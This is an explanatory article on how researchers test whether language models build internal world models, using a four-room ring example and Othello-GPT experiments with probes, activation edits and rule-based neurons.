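# Whether language models that get each step right have accurate internal world models, and how researchers test it

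## What a world model is, and why correct steps do not prove one

A world model is an internal structure, in a mind or a machine, that tracks the state of an environment and how actions change it. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting on any of them (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, 2025). Researchers now ask whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, build world models on their own from sequences of symbols. A model trained on written-out board games names a legal move nearly every time, and one trained on taxi directions nearly always gives a turn that a car could take. They could do this by representing the board or the streets accurately, or by using many local heuristics,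 which are rules that give the right answer in a limited set of situations without representing the whole state.

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model predicts the next one by assigning a probability to each possible token. A token is a word, part of a word or, in some small experiments, a single move such as "left". Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write text, the model adds a likely token to the sequence, then repeats the process with the longer sequence.

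Most language models today are transformers. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists one layer at a time, each mixing in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" comes to reflect "class". The numbers that pass through the layers for a given input are the model's activations. They differ from input to input, while the weights stay fixed after training. If a model keeps track of a board or a street corner, researchers expect to find that information in its activations.

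We can't infer from this recipe what happens inside the model. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that we can learn little from the training objective about how a model meets it. Inferring an accurate internal world model from good predictions is no safer, as a very small world can show.

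### Four rooms in a ring

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) uses a world of four rooms in a ring, with two actions, left and right. The rooms can be numbered 0 to 3. A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. Here it is the number of the current room, while in a board game it would be the position of every piece. A transition is a triple of state, action and resulting state, such as (0, right, 1). Four rooms and two actions make eight transitions, which together describe this world completely.

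| Room | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 (withheld) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

Computer scientists call such a world a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and a rule that gives exactly one result for each pair of state and action. Some actions may not be allowed in some states, and a sequence of actions is valid if each one is allowed in the state where it is taken. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe board games, logic puzzles and street maps this way. On a street map, an intersection is a state, a turn is an action, and a turn onto a street that does not exist is invalid.

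Suppose a learner sees seven of the eight transitions, but not (1, right, 2). A lookup table that stores the answer for each pair of room and action scores 100% on those seven. It has no entry for going right from room 1, and a random guess among the four rooms is correct one time in four. A model that has learned that right undoes left can infer the answer. Left leads from room 2 to room 1, so right must lead from room 1 back to room 2. The seven transitions and the rules of the world entail this answer, meaning that they leave no other possibility.

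Scores on the seven cannot distinguish these two learners. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on how world models generalise beyond expert demonstrations, states formally that zero training error constrains a predictor only on the pairs of state and action in its training data. Even a learner that had missed the link between right and left could find the correct eighth answer by elimination, since right leads from rooms 0, 2 and 3 into 1, 3 and 0, and if no two rooms share a destination, only room 2 remains. Luck aside, a correct answer therefore rules out the bare table but leaves open which regularity the learner used.

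In some worlds, the next step is also too easy to be a useful test. Suppose the training text for the ring lists only actions, such as "left, left, right". Both actions are possible in every room, so a model that picks between them at random always makes a valid step without tracking anything.

Vafa and colleagues give a less trivial case, called cumulative Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. On a grid 1,000 rows high, a model that picks one of the seven columns at random, whatever the position, is sure to make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ positions, and in 1,000⁷ of them, or 99.3%, no column is full. The model has no information about the board, yet its local accuracy, the share of single next steps that are valid or correct,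 is close to perfect.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has fully recovered the automaton, as far as behaviour goes, if it allows all the valid next tokens and no others after every valid history. A high test score doesn't establish this, because a test set holds only a sample of histories, and a model can be very nearly right on next steps without coming close to recovering the world. The random Connect-4 player is so nearly perfect on next steps that a test would probably not reveal the difference, even though it has recovered nothing about the game.

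### Readable, used, consistent

People who say that a network "has a world model" may mean any of three things. The state may be readable, meaning that someone can work out the current room from the activations. The state may be in use, meaning that the network draws on that information when it chooses its output. Or the behaviour may be consistent, meaning that all the network's outputs fit a single set of states and rules. To distinguish these meanings in the ring, suppose the network receives a starting room and a string of actions, such as "0, right, right, left", and has to name the room where the walk ends.

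A probe is a small separate model trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's activations, and it can succeed even if the other model never uses that quantity. For example, one group of activations might correctly track the current room number, while the later layers ignore it and get the answer from a second group that has memorised common strings of actions. A probe would read the room number perfectly, but overwriting it with a different room's number would not change the answer. The answer may well be wrong for an unfamiliar string, so the model's behaviour is not consistent either.

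Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe this possibility in the abstract and think it could easily arise in practice. A network has so many activations that some linear formula will probably recover a simple fact about the world from them, whether or not the network uses that fact. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers work on the idea that networks store concepts as directions among their activations, criticizes this literature for often failing to distinguish between showing that a fact can be recovered and showing that the network uses it.

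A network can also use the state and still behave inconsistently. Suppose changing the room number from 1 to 3 now changes the answer as predicted, but the answer also depends on the route. Moving right from room 1 leads to room 2 if the walker came from room 0, but to room 3 if the walker came from room 2. The room is readable and in use, yet no single floor plan fits both routes, because the same move from the same room leads to different places.

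A network can also use information that a simple probe cannot read. Suppose two on-off units encode whether the room is even or odd by agreeing when it is even and differing when it is odd. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it cannot detect whether the units agree, though a later layer of the network easily could. A milder version of this problem occurred in the Othello experiments, where the success of linear probes depended on how researchers labelled the discs.

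The remaining case is consistent behaviour with no internal state. A complete lookup table would have 8,184 entries, one for every string of one to ten actions from every room. For strings of up to ten actions, its behaviour would fit the ring perfectly, but it would look up each answer without tracking the current room along the way. Li and colleagues give a similar example from tic-tac-toe, where a program could predict every board from a table of move sequences. They find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

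The difference between a lookup table and a world model matters even to someone who cares only about outputs, because tables do not scale. For this toy building, a table covering strings of up to thirty actions would need more than eight billion entries, so consistency over long, varied histories is at least indirect evidence of something more compact. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats this compactness as a matter of degree. A system that merely memorises compresses nothing, a system with a compact model of its target captures real regularities, and most systems sit somewhere in between.

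Even a network that passed on all three counts might be unable to map a new environment, an ability people often assume comes with a world model. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems that hold the same correct map of six places and run the same search on it. They give the same answer to every question about connections and routes, so no question about that map, however hard, can tell them apart. Both then receive a full report of the passages in a new environment. One records a new map, but the other keeps the old one because its learning mechanism no longer works.

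### The dispute over the definition

The proposal of Li and colleagues is an attempt to turn "readable" and "used" into conditions that an experimenter can check. Cut the network at some layer and look at the activations there. They contain a world model if a simple function turns them into a simplified description of the world, and if that description matches what one would get by simplifying the world directly. Write w for the condition of the world, α(w) for the data it gives rise to, f₁ for the part of the network below the cut, g for the simple readout and φ₁ for the simplification. The condition is then

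g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

for every w, or near enough. In the ring, w is everything about the building and the walker, α(w) is the written walk and φ₁(w) is the room number. Both g and φ₁ have to be simple, because with arbitrary functions the condition would hold for any network whatever.

The extra conditions matter because they exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input. If the text names the room after every action, the last token already gives the current room, so finding it in the activations with a probe shows very little. If the text gives only the starting room and the actions, the current room is the starting room plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, wrapping around at four. Because of the wrapping, a linear readout of the input can compute the room only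 for very short walks. Experimenters check for trivial cases with a probe floor, which is the score achievable by predicting the same quantity from simple features of the input, without the model.

A world model is "emergent" if no simple function gets it from the output either. A network trained to name rooms can't meet that condition, because its output is already the room. But if we paint two neighbouring rooms red and the other two blue, and train the network to predict only the colour at the end of the walk, a room number readable from its internal state would qualify, because each colour fits two rooms.

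"Causal" means that the description accounts for some aspect of what the network outputs, so that changing it has a predictable effect. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and two co-authors trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. A world model is "local" if it holds only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that a local model is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

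The definition leaves out the effects of actions, a gap the paper acknowledges and leaves to future work. A network could satisfy every condition by encoding a readable room number that affects its output, yet contain no rule for how moving left or right changes the room. The definition is therefore weaker than the one in *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), which also includes the rules by which states change. It also differs from the approach of Vafa and colleagues, who judge recovery only by which sequences a model can produce. The definition and Vafa's approach lead to opposite conclusions about the complete lookup table, and no experiment will settle that, because the disagreement is about what "world model" should mean.

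The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the wider debate in a two-part essay in early 2025. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* begins with the shortcuts that older systems learned. One network was trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its developers found that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because malignant lesions in their data more often had one beside them. The dispute is over whether language models do the same on a vast scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that they don't, because a network that learns to predict text acquires a compressed and usable representation of the world behind the text. Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun are among those who disagree, and Kambhampati attributes the models' success to approximate retrieval from memory.

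Mitchell found no agreed definition that would let the two sides settle their disagreement. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. For the ring, a floor plan is the map and a device that follows a walk is the orrery. Only a simulator can show where the walker would end up if a door were bricked up.

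In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. Models trained on narrow domains such as Othello offered some evidence, but other work suggested that the same models relied on large "bags of heuristics". She proposed asking of any claimed world model which questions it should be able to answer, how much effort it takes to extract the answers, and how much it would help in new situations. Those questions are now more useful than asking whether a network has a world model or heuristics, since it may have both. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the two kinds of mechanism coexist inside a single network, and that researchers should find out which one handles a given task.

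A system can have an accurate world model without understanding what it models. Gupta and Pruthi retell Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. Someone with a perfect record of which dominoes stand and which fall could predict everything the machine does, but would not learn from it that one particular domino never falls because 641 is prime.

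### The simulator of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards to choose actions, "world model" has an older and narrower meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent acts, the next state depends on the current state and the action, and the agent sees only an observation, which may be partial. A world model is a component that predicts what an action will lead to. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls it explicit if it can be queried directly. For example, given room 1 and the action "move right", it returns room 2, and with repeated queries the agent can plan a route before moving. Designers know where this component is because they built it in. The open question about language models concerns an implicit world model, which nobody built in and which can't be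 queried directly.

The label has since spread well beyond both uses. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that it now covers video generators that do not model actions. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, a company that builds world models, sorts them by what they produce into renderers (images), simulators (states) and planners (actions).

*From Tokens to States* (2026) goes further and fits every language model into the formal definition by treating the text so far as the state and adding a token as the transition. This is mathematically valid, but it makes the question trivial. A model that writes "0, right, 3" has appended its token correctly, so its transition counts as flawless even though the walker is in the wrong room.

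### How researchers test for one

Researchers test whether the state is readable by training a probe on the activations and comparing its score with the probe floor. They test whether the model uses the state by intervening on the activations, changing them to represent room 3 instead of room 1, and checking whether the output changes to match.

Checking consistency requires tests of a model's behaviour. One test compares the continuations a model allows after different histories. They should be the same when two histories end in the same state (sequence compression) and differ when the end states differ (sequence distinction). Another test searches for a valid history that leads the model to an invalid step. A single such case disproves soundness, the property of never producing an invalid step from a valid history.

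*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with an inductive bias probe. The experimenters give each state an arbitrary label, fine-tune the model (train it briefly further) on a few labelled examples, and check whether it labels new examples by state, so that two different walks into room 2 get the same label. Finally, researchers can withhold transitions that the rest of the training data entail, such as the move right from room 1, and check whether the model fills them in.

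## Othello: finding and editing the board inside a move predictor

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs flip to that colour. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, after at most sixty moves, and the player with more discs wins.

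A game record lists only the squares played, in order, so a reader has to work out the colours. The centre starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on E4 and D5. In a game that begins E3, D3, C5, Black's disc on E3 traps the white disc on E4 against the black one on E5 and turns it black. White's disc on D3 does the same to D4 and turns it white. Black's disc on C5 then traps D5 in one line and D4 in another, and turns both black. D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although it never appears in the record. To track the board, a network trained on such records would have to infer the flips, because the records don't show them.

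### A network that sees only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on such records and called it Othello-GPT. Each of its eight layers produces 512 activations for every move in the record. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the same network, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The network's 60 tokens are arbitrary labels, one for each square that starts empty, and nothing in the input shows that D3 and D4 are neighbours or that there is a board.

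The team trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. They then gave each version partial games that were not in its training data and checked whether its top prediction was a legal move. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version, and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

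To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the network on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, yet the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network can't have been reproducing whole games from memory. It could still have been using local heuristics, since a rule of thumb that works after the other three openings may well work after C5 too.

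### Reading the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for the board in the network's activations by training 64 probes, each of which classified one square as black, white or empty. They began with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each of the three answers and pick the answer with the largest sum. These did poorly, misreading 20.4% of squares at the best layer, compared with 27.6% for probes on the same layer of an untrained copy. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine activations nonlinearly, misread only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the untrained copy. The team concluded that the network stored the board, but not in a simple linear form.

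Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had done poorly because of the labels they used. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine" (the current player's colour), "yours" or "empty". These probes were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty never got above 75.0%.

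Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between them. A linear probe can't make that conversion, even if the activations also record whose turn it is, for the same reason it couldn't read even and odd rooms from two on-off units. For a given disc, let s be 1 if it belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when s and t are equal. A linear probe would need weights a and b and a constant k such that as + bt + k is positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

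- The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding them gives k > 0.
- The two white cases require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0. Adding them gives k < 0.

No choice of weights meets all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can meet them, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded with either set of labels. The 75% score also fits this explanation. If half the squares are empty, a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would get about 75% right.

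Nanda and colleagues remark that the relative encoding makes sense in hindsight, because Othello's rules treat the two players alike. A move is legal if it traps "yours" between "mine", whoever is playing. They also found attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the record to another, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They warn generally against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white seemed natural categories to the designers of the first probes, but a linear test built on them barely detected the board.

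### When the probe does the work

Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains why the nonlinear result had not impressed her. The experimenters trained their probes on correct boards, whereas the network received only moves. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the moves, a powerful enough probe could decode them and work out the board itself, even though the network had not.

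Hewitt and Liang had already raised this worry about probes in general in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. To measure how much a probe can learn on its own, they proposed training it on a control task whose answers the network cannot have learned.

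Hewitt and Liang's main example is a probe that reads parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept in every sentence. "Dog", for example, might always be labelled a past-tense verb. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

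A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

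In the Othello experiment, nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones on an untrained network, so their extra power wasn't enough to reconstruct the board from whatever that network preserves. This weakens the objection that the probes work out the board themselves, but doesn't rule it out, because training might have arranged the moves in a form that is easier to decode. The linear result is harder to explain this way, since a linear probe is too simple to replay a game. Mitchell writes that this result made her rethink her position, and that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

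### What the moves already give away

A weak probe can still score well if the answer is easy to get from the input. The record names every filled square, so a linear function of the record can tell occupied squares from empty ones, and a probe that does the same is not evidence of a board inside the model. The record also partly reveals the colours. After E3, D3, C5, someone who noted who placed each disc and ignored every flip would get 62 of the 64 squares right. They would be wrong about E4 and D5, which flipped once, but right about D4, which flipped twice and returned to its original colour.

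Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points, the probe floor and a ceiling, which is the score achievable from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and reports how much of it a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores are R², the proportion of variance explained, for quantities such as coordinates, while Garg uses accuracy for categories. In Othello the highest possible accuracy is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. The floor depends on what information the baseline may use, so Garg trained predictors on three increasingly detailed summaries of the move record, none of which simulates flipping discs. The most detailed summary effectively shows the board as if no disc had ever changed colour. Always giving the most common answer scores 0.46.

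| What the baseline may use | Floor | Linear probe, black/white | Nonlinear probe, black/white | Linear probe, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The last three columns give the share of headroom recovered. In the bottom row, the linear black/white probe has an accuracy of 0.74, below the floor of 0.80, so its share is negative and its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/yours probe reaches 0.986 against a floor of 0.81 for those labels. It recovers (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 92% using unrounded figures. Its gain over the floor is largely the effect of flips, which the record does not include.

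Garg checked the result by giving a linear probe both the no-flip summary and the network's activations. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for the black and white labels, but raised it from 0.808 to 0.989 for the mine and yours labels.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and it scored 0.89, where Li, Hopkins and colleagues had reached 0.983. With the original score, the same formula would give a share of about 90%, though that score comes from different test positions. Garg also points out that a baseline that approximated flips with heuristics would raise the floors and shrink every share in the table. The 92% therefore shows that the activations contain the effects of flips, but not that the network computes them by applying the rule. The same method applies to probes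 that read locations from place names, where spelling can reveal part of the answer.

### Editing the board

None of these checks shows whether the network uses the board. To find out, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board.

After Black opens with E3, White's only disc is on D5, and White can legally play D3, F3 or F5. An experimenter could then edit the network's activations to represent a white disc on E4 instead of a black one. On the edited board, F3 is no longer legal, D3 and F5 still are, and C4, E2 and E6 become legal. No game can reach this board, because Black's move to E3 must flip E4. If the network's top five predictions become those five legal moves, it can't be recalling what usually follows E3.

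Their editing method works backwards from the nonlinear probe. Let x be the activations at one layer for the latest move, and let L measure how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. The method repeatedly applies

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of each step. Each step moves the activations in the direction that most quickly brings the probe's reading closer to the desired board. The network then computes its next layer from the edited activations, and the experimenters edit again.

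Because linear probes work for "mine" and "yours", Nanda and colleagues could make the same kind of edit with a single addition. The probe's weights for "E4 is mine" are a list w of 512 numbers, which give a direction in the space of activations. The probe's score for that answer is w·x, where x is the model's activation, so adding αw to x raises the score by α times the squared length of w. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they add the "mine" direction for that square, and to erase a disc they add the "empty" direction.

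Both teams scored their edits the same way. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Each wrong choice counts twice because an illegal move takes the place of a legal one. The last column shows the unedited network's score, measured against the edited board's legal moves.

| Edit | Method | Average errors | Without the edit |
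|---|---|---|---|
| Change a square, reachable boards | Gradient steps | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Change a square, unreachable boards | Gradient steps | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc | Vector addition | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc | Vector addition | 0.02 | 2.73 |

An average of 0.10 means about one wrong choice in every twenty positions. The low error on unreachable boards is especially informative because the network cannot have memorized the right moves for positions that never occur in a game.

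Editing the activations along the probe's own direction changes the probe's reading by construction, so the new reading isn't evidence that the model uses the board. The model's predicted moves are evidence, because they change as the rules of Othello require on the new board, even though nobody trained the probe to alter them. Editing therefore shows that later layers respond to the information in the activations as a description of the board, which reading the activations alone can't show.

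Li, Hopkins and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depended on. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because those players were trying to win.

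These results don't show that the network uses only the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Editing the board still controlled the predictions at that stage, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network may therefore have more than one way to compute legal moves.

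### Why one edit is not enough

Both methods need edits at several layers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues got their best results by starting at the fourth layer and editing at every later one. In one case, they flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer restored its old colour. The change lasted only when they repeated the edit at later layers. Starting too early made the results worse, because the first layers do not yet contain a reliable board. Editing only the last layers left the network too little computation to work out new moves.

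Nanda and colleagues also found that vector addition fails when applied to too few layers, and they suggest two explanations. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so later layers may still use information from before the edit. The network may also compensate for the edit, as other researchers have seen in language models. In their later paper on the definition of a world model, Li and colleagues suggest something close to the first explanation, that a transformer may read and rewrite its world model at many layers. An effective edit may therefore have to change several layers, even when a probe can read the world model from just one.

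Steering every layer at once makes the edit work, but it doesn't show which explanation is right or where in the network the board information affects the choice of move. Because the layers share a running total, pushes at eight layers also add up, and the resulting activations may be further from normal than any real change on the board would make them. The experiments establish that the board directions control the moves when experimenters hold them in place through much of the network, but not that the network uses one stored board at one point.

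### The same game in other architectures

All the results so far come from one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2. After training on the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. The error rate also depended heavily on the amount of training data. GPT-2 without earlier language training made illegal moves 49.2% of the time after 2,000 random games and still 10.4% of the time after two million.

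Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' activations instead of probing individual squares. They fed the same games to two models, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's in direction. On random games, the average cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical direction, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probe results.

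The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It used models trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still named illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. Activations can also resemble each other because they share simpler information, such as the move number or the last square played. The paper does show that more than one architecture can learn near-perfect legal play, but it doesn't repeat the square-by-square probes or the edits, which are the evidence that Othello-GPT represents and uses the board. Similar probes and edits have also worked on the networks in the next experiment and, in other studies, on networks trained on chess.

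### Conflicting rules in one network

A network trained on two versions of Othello with different rules could represent the board separately for each version or use one representation for both. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this in *MetaOthello* with networks of the same eight-layer design. They trained each network on 40 million games, half from one version and half from another, and compared ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants.

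- NoMidFlip has the same start and the same test for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The boards first diverge when a move traps three or more discs in one line.
- DelFlank has a different starting position, lets players move next to any disc of their own, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them.
- Iago has exactly the rules of Classic but scrambles which token stands for which square.

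Linear probes that classify each square as mine, yours or empty worked in every version. For each pair of games, Chawla and colleagues trained one set of probes on each game and compared the probes' directions in the shared network. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the directions were nearly the same in the early and late layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67.

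To test whether the network uses these similar directions in the same way, the team took a probe's direction for a disc in one game and added it to the activations during the other. These crossed edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits with the game's own probe, even for Classic and DelFlank, whose directions were only moderately alike. The network therefore seems to reuse much of one board representation under both sets of rules. However, the team steered all eight layers at once and acknowledged that this may be too strong an intervention.

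For Classic and Iago, the raw similarity was 0.03, about what unrelated directions would give. The team then looked for the best rotation at each layer, which turns all the directions together and leaves the angles between them unchanged. Rotating the directions this way raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that it can bring even random directions to a similarity of 0.68, well below the 0.98 for Classic and Iago.

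In a further test, the team fitted one rotation to activations from matching Classic and Iago games, pooled across all layers. They then fed the network a Classic record, applied the rotation at a single layer, and checked whether the network predicted the corresponding moves in Iago's tokens. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is uniform guessing. Without the rotation the score was −2.9, because the network gave high probability to the wrong tokens. With the rotation at any one of the first seven layers, the score was close to 1. The internal arrangement of the board therefore does not depend on which token stands for which square. The Classic and Iago boards have the same internal geometry but lie in nearly unrelated directions, whereas the Classic and NoMidFlip boards share directions.

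A shared board is a problem when the same record is legal in both games but leads to different positions. The best prediction then weighs each game's legal moves by the probability that the record comes from that game. In the Classic and NoMidFlip network, the more often the games disagreed about a square, the more its representations differed between them. The fourth and fifth layers also computed a signal for which game was in progress. Steering the components that carry this signal shifted the predictions towards either set of rules. Among moves legal in only one of the games, Classic's share of the probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 with steering in one direction and fell to 0.01 with steering in the other. Steering a comparable attention head outside this group left the share unchanged.

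The Classic and DelFlank network did not represent both boards accurately when a record was legal in both games. A long record of this kind almost certainly comes from Classic, because DelFlank allows many more continuations. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the team expects only about 19 to still be legal in Classic by the tenth move. On records legal in both games, probes at the fifth layer read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. The network could represent a DelFlank board well in ordinary DelFlank games, but did so less accurately on records where training had almost never required it.

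## Othello: one set of rules or many local heuristics?

The probes and edits don't show how Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. A person would replay the game, flipping discs after each move by the same rule for every square and direction. The network might have learned an equally general procedure, or it might combine thousands of local heuristics that each cover a few squares.

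The network has eight layers, too few to replay a full game one move at a time. To know which discs the tenth move flips, a player needs the board as it stood after the ninth. A transformer layer working on the tenth move can use only what lower layers have computed for the first nine, so replaying a sixty-move game would take up to sixty steps in sequence. Whatever its method, the network has to do most of the work in parallel.

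### Neurons that respond to a few squares

In each layer of Othello-GPT, attention heads first bring in information from earlier moves, and then 2,048 neurons process the result. Neuron i computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get a strength Hᵢ. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, vᵢ, multiplied by that strength. Together, the neurons in a layer add

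Σ Hᵢvᵢ

to the activations. Each neuron can therefore act as an if-then rule, with the condition in its input weights and the consequence in vᵢ.

In 2024, a group of student researchers examined these neurons and concluded that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small region. Mitchell describes one of their examples in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. A neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a sensible guess, because the move may well have trapped B4 and C4 against a disc of the same colour on D4, and all three discs would then belong to the opponent of the player whose turn is next. But A4 may have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 and C4 keep their colours and the rule is wrong. The correct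 board then emerges only in later layers.

The students traced part of the condition to a first-layer neuron that suppresses the other neuron unless B4 appears earlier in the record. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. They also found that the probes' readings of individual squares rose and fell repeatedly over the first five layers, as one would expect if many fallible rules were offsetting each other's errors.

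A move in Othello is legal if it traps discs along a line, and the board has 1,036 such lines, counting every starting square, direction and length. The students found 610 neurons that each detect a group of lines that make a particular square legal, with very few misses or false alarms (an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 positions). Such neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered about three quarters of the lines.

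Switching off one of these detectors in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, so no single one of them matters much. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%. The students suggest that the last-layer neurons even out the predictions, since every legal move is equally likely in random games. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which could help because corners are rarely legal early on. The students acknowledged that these results don't rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

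### How much the rules explain

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules across the network by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here, the questions could be whether a square was "mine", "yours" or empty, whether it was the latest move, and whether that move had flipped it. Each tree predicted how strongly its neuron would respond after at most four questions. Any path that ends in a predicted strong response gives a readable rule, such as "C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine". Those conditions make C1 a legal move.

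In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The others may respond to conditions that take more than four questions to check, or take part in calculations spread over many neurons.

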